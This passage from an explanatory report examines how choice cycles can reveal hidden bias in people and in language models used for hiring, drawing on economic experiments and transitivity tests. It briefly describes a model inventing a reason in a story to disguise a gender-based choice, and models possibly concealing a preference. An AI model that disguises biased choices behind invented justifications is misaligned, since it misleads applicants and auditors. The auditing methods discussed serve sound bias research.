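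The unconscious explanation is also plausible for language models. They learn associations between gender and work from their training text, and later training may teach them to discount these associations only when gender is obviously the issue. This would fit the gap that Li and colleagues found between GPT-4o's direct answers and its decisions as invented characters. But the two tasks differed in much more than the number of attributes, so a rule or a concern for appearances would also fit the result.

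Some evidence suggests that training has changed how models treat women. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested 13 models by asking for a yes or no on job applications. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, had a yes rate 1.92 percentage points higher for men than for women. Ten of the 12 newer models significantly favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, and the other two showed no clear gap. Newer models also tended to favour minority candidates, which suggests that the same training may have caused both changes. These results do not show whether the newer models still have a hidden preference for men.

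When the candidates differ only in gender, models often pick the woman, as the manager does. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, across all the models tested, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men. With one prompt meant to reduce bias, LLaMA 13B was up to three times as likely to hire the woman. This looks like overcorrection, which a rule or a concern for appearances could produce.

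*Acmite* (2026), which presents a method for reducing gender bias, includes a story that shows how a model might disguise such a choice. The prompt described a man and a woman with identical interview scores and asked the model to continue the story. Without the bias-reduction method, the model invented a final interview in which the woman showed "exceptional creativity", and the committee hired her. A model that followed an open rule about ties could have given the rule as the reason. But this is a single piece of fiction, and a story about two equal candidates almost has to include something that separates them.

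There is less evidence for the manager's other habit, picking the man when the candidates differ in other ways. Rozado drew each pair of CVs from a set of ten for the same profession, so the two candidates differed in more than their names. A figure 8 could reveal a preference for men only if men won most of these comparisons, but all 22 models favoured women. The CVs were very similar, though, so the models may have treated them as equal. A choice between a candidate with an MBA and one with a PhD would be a better test.

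Judgements of single applications are also evidence against a hidden preference for men. In all three of Cunningham and de Quidt's explanations, an implicit preference has the most influence when someone judges a candidate alone. A hidden preference for men should therefore show clearly when a model assesses one application at a time, but most of the models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* still favoured women. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models scored the same Japanese CVs an average of 0.16 points higher under women's names, and the difference was significant for four of the five.

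The hiring studies fit an ordinary preference for women better than a hidden preference for men. Keita and colleagues found higher salary estimates for men, but this is a weak exception because the estimates may partly be predictions of what employers will pay. The studies do not rule out a figure 8, because none of them gave the same model all four choices.

It is also uncertain whether language models respond to single assessments as the theory predicts. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that Gemini 2.0 Flash gave some implicit signals more weight when it ranked several candidates than when it scored them one by one. That would fit a different psychological finding, that people become more sensitive to an attribute when they can compare options directly.

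### Could something else produce a figure 8?

Greater sensitivity to gender cannot produce such a cycle by itself. Several economic theories hold that people give an attribute more or less weight depending on how much it varies among the options. All four of the manager's comparisons contain one man and one woman, so gender varies by the same amount each time. These theories therefore predict that gender should help the woman every time or the man every time. Complexity is also an unlikely explanation. A manager who has more to compare may give less attention to gender, but this should weaken the preference for women, not turn it into a preference for men.

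A chooser might also learn something from the set of options. Suppose a manager prefers women but thinks that whichever degree the man holds must be better, because men tend to get better degrees. This manager would make all four choices in the cycle. Cunningham and de Quidt consider this far-fetched when the degrees are familiar.

A label can produce a figure 8 without bias if it is evidence of quality. The 2016 paper gives the example of two bottles of whisky, one with a "Whisky of the Year" label. If both bottles are the same brand, a buyer does not care which one has the label. If the brands differ, the buyer picks the labelled bottle because the label is evidence that its brand is good. These choices form a figure 8 with two ties, even though the buyer is sensible. A judge model could do the same when it compares two products or answers, one of which has an award. A figure 8 is therefore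 better evidence of bias when the attribute gives no information about the quality of the other features.

Equivalence can also fail. Suppose a manager has no implicit preference about gender but has an implicit preference for PhDs, whose influence is 3 when the man holds the PhD and 0 when the woman does. The explicit values are 1 for an MBA, −1 for a PhD, 0.5 for a woman and −0.5 for a man. The male PhD then beats the female MBA by 1.5 to −1.5, and the male MBA beats the female PhD by 0.5 to −0.5. The woman wins when both candidates have the same degree. This produces the same figure 8, so a researcher who assumed Equivalence would wrongly infer an implicit preference for men.

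Finally, the choices may come from a mixture of rankings, as Chawla and colleagues propose for language models. A researcher therefore needs to know which candidate usually wins and how reliably the model makes each of the four choices.

### How much depends on Dilution?

Even if the figure 8 is genuine, its direction depends on Dilution. The algebra showed only that κ(b − a) must be positive, which is the case if an implicit preference for men gains influence when the degrees differ or if an implicit preference for women loses influence.

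Swapping the explicit and implicit preferences in the worked example shows this. The explicit value is now 1 for men and −1 for women, and the manager has an implicit preference for women, with an influence of 2 when only gender differs and 0.5 when the degrees differ too. With matching degrees, the woman wins by 1 to −1. With different degrees, the man wins by 0.5 to −0.5. The manager makes the same four choices as before.

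More choices of the same kind would not show whether a preference for men is growing or a preference for women is shrinking, because any set of choices that fits one also fits the other, as long as the explicit values change to match. Dilution settles the question by assumption. The assumption is reasonable if people hide a preference best when there are other possible reasons for their choice, but the cycle does not prove that they make decisions this way.

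Each of the three explanations supports Dilution only under certain conditions. Concern for appearances can have the opposite effect if the observer already expects one candidate to win. For example, picking a man with a PhD over a woman with a Nobel Prize reveals more about the manager's attitude to women than picking him over a woman with a PhD, even though the first pair differs in more ways. Cunningham and de Quidt avoid this problem by assuming that the observer expects the manager to find the two candidates about equally good.

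The unconscious explanation is less robust. It guarantees Dilution if the candidates vary in only two attributes, or if only one attribute has an association that the manager wants to correct. With more attributes and more associations, an extra difference can reduce the influence of gender. A simple comparison of MBAs and PhDs would qualify, but full CVs, with their names, schools, hobbies and gaps in employment, probably would not. An unconscious association against men can also appear as an implicit preference for men if the manager thinks the association is too weak and tries to strengthen it.

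If a model picks women from identical pairs and men from mixed pairs, an employer may not need to know which preference is the hidden one. The model treats men better in the mixed pairs either way, and real applicants are nearly always different in several respects. The employer does need to know whether the pattern continues as the differences increase. Researchers could test this by adding a different university, then different experience, and giving each version to the man and the woman equally often. If Dilution holds and the model implicitly favours men, the advantage for men should grow or stay the same with each addition. If the advantage grew and then shrank, Dilution would be wrong for that model, and a figure 8 based on degrees would be a poor guide to how the model treats complete applications.

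In a stronger test, researchers would create the bias themselves. They could train a model to favour men in a wide range of hiring decisions, then train it to favour women when the applications are identical. If the first preference survived in mixed comparisons and grew as the applications differed in more ways, Dilution would fairly describe the effect of this kind of training. If the second round of training removed the preference everywhere, or left it only in certain professions, researchers would have less reason to interpret a figure 8 in a language model the way they would interpret one in a person.

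## Has the method found bias in people?

The evidence comes mainly from three experiments, on charity, welfare payments and hiring. In each, some people seemed to favour one side more when their choice revealed less about their motives. Only the charity and hiring experiments recorded enough choices per person to check for cycles.

### Earlier experiments on excuses

Psychologists were varying how much a choice revealed long before economists had a theory of implicit preferences. Snyder, Kleck and colleagues (1979), in *Avoidance of the handicapped*, found that people sat further from a disabled person when they had another reason for choosing their seat. Cunningham and de Quidt point out that this doesn't prove anyone was inconsistent, because participants may have had consistent preferences that differed from each other's. Someone who follows a ranking can choose in the direction of the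 cycle in at most three of the four choices in a figure 8. So if each participant makes one choice, the group's results prove inconsistency only if more than 75% of people, on average, choose in that direction. Snyder and colleagues' results did not meet this threshold.

*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of how people justify such choices in hiring and college admissions. Participants favoured candidates because of their gender or race, then exaggerated the importance of whatever qualifications those candidates had. This let them look unbiased to themselves and others. An employer who does this for every male candidate will pick the man whichever of two qualifications he has, as in the mixed comparisons of a figure 8.

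### Risk as an excuse for selfishness

*Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (Exley, 2016) tested whether people use risk as an excuse not to give. Participants first chose between $10 for themselves and various amounts for a charity, which showed how much the charity had to receive before they would give up the $10. They then chose between sure payments and lotteries. Some lotteries paid $10 to the participant and others paid the larger amount to the charity, each with one of seven probabilities from 5% to 95%. A second experiment repeated the procedure with another participant in place of the charity.

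Exley found that people treated risk to the charity much like risk to themselves when both options benefited the same recipient. When they had to choose between money for themselves and money for the charity, they were more willing to take a risk for themselves and less willing to take one for the charity.

Exley compared average valuations, whereas Cunningham and de Quidt looked for cycles in each person's choices. Like Exley, they left out people whose answers to the first question were inconsistent or off the scale. The remaining 86 participants each faced seven probabilities, giving 602 chances to observe a cycle. At each probability, the researchers picked out sure payments and lotteries that the participant should have found about equally good, then looked for three patterns.

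| Options | Selfish cycle | Safe cycle | Risky cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure payment or lottery, both for the participant | Sure payment | Lottery | Sure payment |
| Sure payment or lottery, both for the charity | Lottery | Lottery | Sure payment |
| Sure payment for the participant or lottery for the charity | Participant's money | Sure payment | Lottery |
| Sure payment for the charity or lottery for the participant | Participant's money | Sure payment | Lottery |
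| Sure payment for the charity or sure payment for the participant | Charity's money | Not used | Not used |

The safe and risky cycles are figure 8s about risk, and the selfish cycle is a pair of parallel triangles. In the selfish cycle, the participant lets the charity have the money when both payments are sure, but keeps it when either one is risky. Neither a dislike of risk nor a taste for it can explain this, because the participant accepts a lottery for themselves but turns down one for the charity.

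To see how often chance would produce these patterns, Cunningham and de Quidt simulated people who answered at random.

| Cycle | Participants | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 18.1% | 8.3% |
| Safe | 10.3% | 8.3% |
| Risky | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| Any of the three | 33% | 25% |

Only the selfish cycles were clearly more common than expected by chance. The 95% confidence interval for safe cycles ran from 7.3% to 14.4%, which includes the random rate. Still, safe cycles were about twice as common as risky ones, whereas random answers would produce both equally often.

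Cunningham and de Quidt classed 44 participants, or 51%, as implicitly selfish because they had at least one selfish cycle. But a person answering at random has an 8.3% chance of a selfish cycle at each of seven probabilities, so about 46% of such people would also have at least one. The 33 participants with two or more selfish cycles are better evidence, because random answers would produce only about nine.

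The evidence about individual attitudes to risk is weaker. Of the 86 participants, 26 had safe cycles but no risky ones, 13 had risky cycles but no safe ones, eight had both and 39 had neither. Eleven of the 26 had more than one safe cycle, and four of the 13 had more than one risky cycle. Random answers would put about six people in each of these last two groups.

The finding about selfishness also depends on a choice that participants did not make. Cunningham and de Quidt inferred the last row of the first table from the opening question. They assumed that preferences scale with the amounts, so someone who would rather give the charity $14 than keep $10 would also rather give it $7 than keep $5. Exley's analysis relies on the same assumption. Without it, the other four choices in the selfish cycle fit a ranking in which the participant's own money always comes first. Someone who is generous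 with $10 but not with smaller sums could therefore look implicitly selfish without hiding any selfishness.

The opening question also made it impossible to observe the opposite, generous cycle, in which a participant keeps the money when both payments are sure but gives it away when one is risky. Exley had set the charity's amount just high enough for participants to prefer giving, so the experiment never offered sure payments at which they would rather keep the money. Selfish cycles can therefore be compared only with random answers, whereas safe cycles can be compared with risky ones. If generous cycles had been equally common, the results would suggest that people are inconsistent about charity rather than secretly selfish.

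A separate task provides some outside evidence. It gave participants what economists call moral wiggle room, here the chance to make a potentially selfish choice without finding out its consequences. About 11% of participants with none of the three cycles did so. The rate was about 17 percentage points higher for people with selfish cycles and 23 points higher for people with safe cycles, though both differences were significant only at the 10% level. The task may therefore measure how people handle uncertainty as much as it measures selfishness.

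### Race and welfare payments

DeSante (2013), in *Working Twice as Hard to Get Half as Far*, asked a representative sample of Americans to recommend welfare payments for two applicants shown side by side. Participants could divide up to $1,500 between the applicants, and anything left over would help reduce the deficit. Names such as Latoya and Emily suggested whether an applicant was Black or White. Some participants saw two applicants of the same race, and others saw one Black and one White applicant. About half also saw an assessment of each applicant's work ethic.

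Each of the 753 participants judged only one pair, so no individual could produce a cycle. Cunningham and de Quidt instead examined whether the average payment to an applicant depended on the race of the other applicant. Their estimates for the 378 participants who saw no assessment of work ethic imply these average payments:

| Pair | Black applicant | White applicant |
|---|---|---|
| One Black and one White applicant | $595 | $551 |
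| Two applicants of the same race | $559 | $586 |

In mixed pairs, participants gave the Black applicant about $44 more than the White applicant, but they gave applicants in all-White pairs about $27 more each than applicants in all-Black pairs. The gap therefore shifted by $71 in favour of White applicants between mixed and same-race pairs (p = 0.02). Among participants who saw the assessments of work ethic, the shift was $66, with weaker statistical support (p = 0.08).

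Across the whole experiment, applicants received an average of $34 more beside a White applicant than beside a Black one. Five of the six comparisons behind this average showed a difference in the same direction, although only one was statistically significant by itself.

Cunningham and de Quidt interpret these results as an implicit preference for White applicants. Dilution alone doesn't support this interpretation, because it covers cases where race always differs and other attributes are added, while here race itself changes from different to the same. They therefore also assume that an implicit racial preference has more influence when both applicants have the same race. This is plausible because low payments to two Black applicants could have many explanations, while paying the Black applicant less in a mixed pair would point more clearly to race. If race instead has more influence in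 mixed pairs, the same payments would imply an implicit preference for Black applicants.

The analysis also assumes that payments rise in proportion to how highly participants value an applicant. Without this assumption, averages over different people would not reveal an average preference. Another difficulty is that the names may have suggested social class as well as race. Finally, 31% of participants gave away the full $1,500, so they could not give more to one applicant without taking money from the other. Cunningham and de Quidt expect that this limit made an implicit preference harder to detect.

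### A hiring experiment designed for the purpose

In *Explicit and Implicit Belief-Based Gender Discrimination*, Barron, Ditlmann and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment around the theory. They wanted to study discrimination based on beliefs about who will do better, and to rule out taste-based discrimination, in which an employer prefers not to deal with a certain group.

Eighty people first took a general knowledge quiz, a word search and a logic test, and became the job candidates. Another 240 people, mostly students in Berlin, acted as employers. An employer could earn €6 by hiring whichever of two candidates had done better on the logic test. The candidates had already finished, would never meet the employers or learn their decisions, and earned nothing extra if an employer picked them. An employer who disliked working with women therefore had no reason to avoid hiring one. Men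 and women did about equally well on the logic test, although the candidates expected men to do better.

Employers saw each candidate's gender and, for some candidates, a certificate for scoring in the top 30% on the knowledge quiz or the word search. Each employer made nine choices. The first was between a man and a woman with different certificates, and two later ones were between a man and a woman with the same certificate. After each choice, employers could accept 10 cents to have a random draw decide instead, which let them show that they thought the candidates were about equal.

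Employers hired the man 57% of the time when the certificates matched and 58% when they differed. These averages give no sign that bias increases when it is easier to hide. Barron and colleagues then used the two choices between equally qualified candidates to sort the employers into four groups.

| Choices between equally qualified candidates | Share of employers | Hired the man when certificates differed |
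|---|---|---|
| Man both times | 25.8% | 64% |
| Woman both times | 12.9% | 65% |
| One man and one woman | 31.7% | 56% |
| Sold both choices | 29.6% | 46% |

Employers in the first three groups kept at least one of their two choices. Barron and colleagues call those who picked the man both times explicit discriminators against women, and those who picked the woman both times explicit discriminators against men. When the certificates differed, both groups hired the man about equally often.

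Hiring the man once doesn't prove bias, because the employer may have preferred his certificate. Half the employers saw a man with the knowledge certificate and a woman with the word certificate, and the other half saw the reverse. Among employers who had favoured women when the certificates matched, 62.5% hired the man when he had the knowledge certificate and 66.7% did when he had the word certificate. If these employers had cared only about certificates, the two figures would add up to 100%. They add up to 129.2%, so at least 29.2% of the group, and at most 62.5%, would have hired the man whichever certificate he had.

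Barron and colleagues estimate that 4% to 8% of all employers discriminated implicitly against women. The estimate is based on only 31 people, and the evidence that the lower bound is above zero is borderline (p = 0.052). They found no implicit bias against women among the employers who sold both choices between equally qualified candidates.

Barron and colleagues also checked whether noise might have produced the result. The same analysis found no implicit bias against men or against either certificate, which makes noise a less likely explanation. Employers who hired a man in the first choice may also have picked women later to balance their hires. They tested this by classifying employers on only one of the two choices with matching certificates. The lower bound was 31.0% when they used the earlier choice and 21.8% when they used the later one. Balancing may therefore explain part of the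 pattern, but probably not all of it.

Barron and colleagues also looked for triangles in each employer's choices. For example, an employer might hire a man with a knowledge certificate over a woman with a word certificate. But the same employer might favour the word certificate when both candidates were women, and show no preference for the man when he and a woman both had knowledge certificates. The researchers found such triangles in 9.6% of employers. A triangle could also come from an implicit preference about certificates, so they had to assume that any implicit preference concerned gender. Some of the triangles may be random errors.

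### Do the choices reveal a motive?

The selfish cycles in Exley's data and the reversals in the hiring experiment are hard to explain as random errors, but neither experiment independently measured what participants privately wanted. Moral wiggle room came closest to providing such a measure, but the link was weak.

Barron and colleagues looked for signs that employers were making excuses. After the first choice, they asked employers how much they would pay to replace a random candidate with one who held each certificate. Employers valued the word certificate about 9 cents more, relative to the knowledge certificate, if they had just seen it on the man's CV (p = 0.067). This resembles the shifting criteria that Norton and colleagues described. But the shift was largest, at 23 cents, among employers who openly favoured men and so had less need of an excuse. Among those who had favoured women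 with matching certificates, it was about 12 cents and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

An employer could also have made these choices knowingly. Many German organisations have a policy of hiring the woman when candidates are equally qualified, and an employer who believed that men were better at logic might have followed the same rule. The employers chose anonymously, so they probably worried less about what others would think than they would have in an ordinary workplace. They may still have wanted to see themselves as fair, but the experiment can't separate that wish from the habit of following a rule.

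What an employer should do about the bias depends on whether people know they have it. Barron and colleagues suggest that people who don't know they are biased may change once someone tells them, and cite a study in which teachers graded less unfairly after learning about their own biases. Someone who knowingly hides a bias would need a different remedy, such as having to decide how much each qualification counts before seeing the candidates.

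## How can bias be told apart from noise?

Researchers can ask a language model the same question hundreds of times, which few people would tolerate. This lets them estimate the probability that the model picks each candidate and check whether these probabilities fit a ranking.

Repeating a question does not remove chance altogether. Suppose a judge model finds three candidates equally good and picks at random. If a researcher asks about each pair 21 times and takes the majority, each majority is still equally likely to favor either candidate, so the majorities form a cycle 25% of the time, just as single answers would. At temperature 0, where a model gives its most probable answer every time, it will almost always repeat its choice between two nearly equal candidates, even if a small change in wording would reverse it. Agreement between repeated answers therefore means little unless the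 wording also varies.

### Transitivity for choices that vary

Psychologists and economists have restated transitivity in several ways for choices that vary. Let P(A over B) be the probability that the chooser picks A when offered A and B.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least 50%, then P(A over C) is also at least 50%, so the majority choices must fit a ranking. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that, in that case, P(A over C) is at least as high as the higher of the other two probabilities. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the gap between A and C is the widest, so A should beat C most reliably. The Bradley–Terry model always meets both conditions, as in the earlier example with weights of 4, 2 and 1, where the probabilities were 67%, 67% and 80%.

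The triangle inequality limits how strongly the choices can lean towards a cycle:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

The condition must hold for any three options, in either direction around the cycle. Someone who tosses a coin for every choice has a total of 1.5, and someone who always follows the cycle has a total of 3.

### How consistent rankings add up to a cycle

A chooser can violate weak stochastic transitivity even if it follows a ranking in every choice. Suppose a judge model uses one of three equally likely rankings each time it answers.

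| Ranking in use | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A (2/3) | B (2/3) | C (2/3) |

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every ranking behind them is transitive. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a student who meets his adviser three times a week. He offers her two of three meeting places, and she picks the nearer one. She teaches in a different building each day, so her ranking of the places by distance changes. As a result, she prefers the alumni center to the library, the library to the coffee shop, and the coffee shop to the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time.

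If a researcher asks this kind of chooser about each pair once, the choices will follow the cycle about 30% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3) and the reverse cycle about 4% of the time. The total of about 33% is higher than the 25% expected from coin tosses, so a cycle rate above chance does not prove that the chooser's preferences are ever inconsistent.

The triangle inequality can rule out a mixture of rankings. Any one ranking matches at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so a mixture can match at most two-thirds of them on average. For a cycle of four choices, such as the figure 8, the limit is three-quarters. Cunningham and de Quidt use that threshold for groups of people, and the same arithmetic applies to one model's repeated answers.

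Meeting one condition doesn't guarantee meeting the other. Regenwetter and colleagues describe another adviser who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. The majorities fit the ranking A, B, C. But the total for the triangle inequality is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which is above the limit of 2, so this adviser can't be following a mixture of rankings. A mixture with the same first two rates would pick A over C at least 80% of the time.

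These limits assume that the pair being compared does not affect which ranking the model uses. Suppose a judge model ranks candidates by experience when it compares two women, but by leadership when it compares a woman with a man. Each choice could follow a sensible ranking, yet the model could still produce the same cycle every time. Choices that exceed the limits may therefore indicate that the model's criteria change with the pair, which is how an implicit preference works.

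### What the human evidence shows

Regenwetter and colleagues used the triangle inequality to re-examine the psychologist Amos Tversky's famous 1969 report that people chose in cycles between gambles where a slightly better chance of winning came with a slightly smaller prize. Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept the eight who seemed most likely to produce cycles, and had them choose 20 times between each pair of five gambles. Regenwetter and colleagues found that the choices of six of the eight exceeded the limits for a mixture of rankings, but only one person's did so by a statistically significant amount.

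They found little more in other researchers' data. Of 107 sets of choices by groups of people, 12 exceeded the limits. Four did so significantly, about as many as a test at the 5% level would produce by chance. The share was higher in another experiment they reanalysed, where four of 12 birds exceeded the limits significantly.

Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own version of Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Of the 54 resulting sets of choices, 23 fitted a mixture of rankings perfectly and two violated it significantly. Chance alone should produce two or three significant violations. But both violations came from the same student, with p-values below 0.01, so that student may really have had cyclic preferences. The test was fairly sensitive, since it detected 76.6% of violations in simulated data.

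These results also show that counting cycles can mislead. The student with the two violations produced 29 cyclic triples out of 200 with one set of gambles and 46 with another. Twelve other sets of choices contained more than 29 cyclic triples without violating the model significantly, and six of those fitted it perfectly. The count also depends on where a reversal occurs. In a ranking of 102 options, reversing one choice creates one cyclic triple if the two options are two places apart, but 100 if they are at opposite ends.

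A judge model could pass this test and still be biased. If it follows a fully cyclic, biased rule in a third of its answers and picks at random in the rest, it will choose in the direction of the cycle two-thirds of the time, which is just within the limit. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture containing intransitive preferences might also fit their data, but they prefer the mixture of rankings because it is simpler and very few patterns of choice would fit it.

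### Do the cycles favour one direction?

Another way to look for structure is to compare a cycle with its reverse. As the first section showed, the two are equally likely under the Bradley–Terry model if each answer is independent of the others. This holds for cycles of any length, because the score differences around a cycle always cancel:

(s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0

A large imbalance between the two directions is therefore evidence against the model.

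In an imaginary audit of a hiring model, the auditor prepares 200 sets of three candidates: a woman with an MBA, a woman with a PhD and a man with a PhD. The model compares every pair in a set once. Before looking at the answers, the auditor predicts that the model will pick the female MBA over the female PhD, the female PhD over the male PhD, and the male PhD over the female MBA. As an earlier section explained, this cycle could come from an implicit preference for men or for PhDs.

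| Result | Number of sets |
|---|---|
| Predicted cycle | 40 |
| Reverse cycle | 10 |
| No cycle | 150 |

The model produced 50 cycles in 200 sets, or 25%, the same rate that coin tosses would produce on average. An auditor who only counted cycles would find nothing unusual. But if both directions were equally likely, there should be about 25 cycles in each, with a standard deviation of √(50 × ½ × ½), or about 3.5. The predicted cycle occurred 40 times, 15 more than expected, for a z-score of about 4.2. An imbalance this large in either direction would occur by chance about once in 40,000 audits.

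The candidates can differ from set to set, because the two directions are equally likely within each set. However, the sets need to be independent. If the auditor built all 200 sets from the same few CVs, one odd CV could produce many of the cycles, and the z-score would exaggerate the evidence.

An imbalance shows that the Bradley–Terry model does not fit, but the choices may still follow a ranking most of the time. The adviser with probabilities of 90%, 90% and 70% would produce one cycle about 24% of the time and its reverse less than 1% of the time, even though his majority choices are transitive. A mixture of rankings can also favour one direction; with the three equally likely rankings above, one cycle is eight times as common as the other. If the model answers each question separately, no mixture can produce a given cycle more than 8/27 (about 30%) of the time. The audit's 20% is below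 that limit, so a mixture could explain it.

*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) develops more general tests from the same principle. The main tests are for results on a scale, such as the margin in a basketball game. If each team has one score, the expected margins around any three teams must add up to zero, so an expected total other than zero indicates a cyclic pattern. In simulations, the tests were much better at detecting such patterns than the classical test, which counts cyclic triples. The comparisons must contain at least one loop, because if the only games are A against B and B against C, some set of scores will always fit the results.

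Researchers who study people have often tested whether a predicted cycle outnumbers its reverse, or whether cycles are more common than chance. Regenwetter and colleagues object that one of these approaches leads to a contradiction and the other can confirm two incompatible theories with the same data. An imbalance between a cycle and its reverse is therefore a reason for the auditor to investigate further, but it doesn't establish a cause.

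### How careless mistakes can look like bias

A model that sometimes answers at random can also produce an imbalance. Chawla and colleagues allow for such lapses by adding a lapse rate, α, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

The model picks at random in a share α of its answers and follows its scores in the rest. Suppose α is 10%, A is much better qualified than B, and B is much better qualified than C. Half of the random answers are right, so the model makes a mistake in 5% of comparisons. The cycle A over B, B over C, C over A needs only one mistake and occurs 4.5% of the time. The reverse cycle needs two mistakes and occurs about 0.2% of the time.

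The size of the imbalance depends on the gap in qualifications. The table assumes a 10% lapse rate and equal score gaps between A and B and between B and C.

| Gap in score | A over B, B over C, C over A | Reverse cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 0.8% |
| Very large | 4.5% | 0.2% |

With a gap of 0.5, the better candidate wins about 61% of the time and the imbalance almost disappears. With very large gaps, an audit of 200 sets would produce about nine cycles in one direction and probably none or one in the other. An auditor could mistake this for bias if the female MBA was always the best candidate and the male PhD always the worst. Lapses are another reason to follow Cunningham and de Quidt's advice to use options that the chooser finds about equally good.

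Lapses at a constant rate are unlikely to explain the whole result of the imaginary audit. If the model answered at random 40% of the time and the gaps were very large, 200 sets would produce about 26 cycles in one direction and six in the other, which matches the audit's ratio of four to one. But no combination of gaps and lapse rate can raise the probability of a cycle in either direction above 4/27, or about 30 in 200 sets. The chance of 40 or more cycles in one direction would then be at most about 3%.

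One cycle could appear more often than its reverse simply because mistakes are more common in some comparisons than others. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023) give the example of someone who always ranks A above B and B above C, but makes a mistake in 5% of choices between A and B, 5% between B and C, and 25% between A and C. This person would choose A over B, B over C and C over A about 23% of the time, and the reverse cycle about 0.2% of the time. The probabilities of the three choices in the first cycle add up to 2.15, which violates the triangle inequality's limit of 2, so a violation doesn't prove that the underlying preferences are cyclic.

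The auditor can learn more by repeating the test with the sexes swapped, using a man with an MBA, a man with a PhD and a woman with a PhD. The imbalance should keep its direction if it came from qualifications or an implicit preference for PhDs, and reverse if it came from an implicit preference for men.

It also helps to simulate what the audit would find if the model were unbiased. The auditor estimates each candidate's score and the model's lapse rate, uses them to generate thousands of artificial audits, and counts how many have an imbalance as large as the real one. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to the number of cycles. They had eight models each make 20,000 choices between films, then compared the share of cyclic triples with two simulations, one based on coin tosses and the other on the Bradley–Terry scores estimated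 for each model.

Both simulations used the same pairs of films as the real experiment, with the same number of comparisons for each. This matters because Jee and Shaw deliberately asked more often about films with similar scores, where chance produces the most cycles. Comparing a model's choices with coin tosses alone would show only that they were not completely random. The Bradley–Terry simulation can show whether there are more cycles than a single ranking with ordinary noise would produce.

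Formal tests are harder to design than these simulations because weak stochastic transitivity allows a range of probabilities, and ordinary significance tests can give the wrong answer at the edge of that range. Statisticians are still working on alternatives, such as the one in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026).

### What response times add

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to separate preferences from noise. People usually answer faster when they strongly prefer one option than when the two seem about equally good, so a fast answer is a sign that the person, at that moment, leaned strongly towards the option they chose.

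Suppose someone usually picks A over B but sometimes picks B. The researchers count how many times the person chose A within one second, within two seconds and so on, and do the same for B. Faster choices are taken to reflect stronger leanings, so if A's count is at least as high as B's at every time limit, strong leanings towards A were at least as common as equally strong leanings towards B. The average leaning must then favour A, whatever the shape of the noise, as long as the noise averages out to zero. If the few choices of B were very fast, however, the person might prefer B on average, and the method would be inconclusive.

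Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments on gambles. In one, 60 people each made 960 choices. In the other, 30 people each made 200 choices in a brain scanner. The method could identify a preference in 57% of choices in the larger experiment and 77% in the smaller one. To classify a loop of three or more gambles as transitive or not, it had to identify the preference at every step, which was possible for 21% of loops in the larger experiment and 54% in the smaller one.

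Most of the loops the method could classify were transitive. An average of 19% per person in the larger experiment and 14% in the smaller one were cyclic. Among the loops that violated weak stochastic transitivity, the method confirmed a cyclic preference in 19% of cases in the larger experiment and 40% in the smaller one. The rest could have been noise or real cycles. In the confirmed cycles, people often accepted a series of small cuts in the prize for small improvements in the odds, then gave up a large improvement in the odds to get the large prize back.

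These results suggest that cyclic preferences are more common than Regenwetter and colleagues concluded. Both findings can be right, because a chooser can stay within the limits for a mixture of rankings and still have a cyclic average preference. But the Zurich method relies on a consistent link between speed and strength of preference. It also estimates the distribution of response times from at most a few dozen repetitions, so some of the cycles it confirmed may be errors.

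The method would be difficult to use on language models because a model that answers with one word takes about the same time whichever option it picks. The amount of reasoning a model writes before answering might be a substitute, but researchers would first have to show that models write more when two options are closer.

### Tests on Llama models

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are now old, on five sets of gambles of the kind Tversky had used. It presented the questions in six formats, for example with the odds as fractions or as percentages. Each model chose 20 times between each pair of gambles in each format, for a total of 60,000 choices across all models.

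For every combination of model, gambles and format, the researchers tested both weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of rankings. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one explanation predicts the data than another. Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten against the mixture of rankings and one against weak stochastic transitivity. The mixture of rankings was usually the best explanation.

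All 11 failures came from versions that Meta had trained to chat or follow instructions, and seven came from a single model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred when the questions gave the odds as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize. Every format used the same gambles, so a preference about gambles alone cannot explain this pattern. Song and colleagues suggest that the additional training may have made the models' answers more variable, but they did not test this.

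The low failure rate may make the models look more coherent than they were. Song and colleagues point out that only 12% of all possible sets of choice probabilities for five options satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, and only 5% fit a mixture of rankings. Yet a model that ignores the gambles and picks at random will pass both tests, because probabilities of 50% meet both conditions. So will a model that always picks the first gamble it sees, because the researchers combined the answers from both orders. The untuned models' lack of failures therefore does not show that they had preferences.

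### Can one model contain several rankings?

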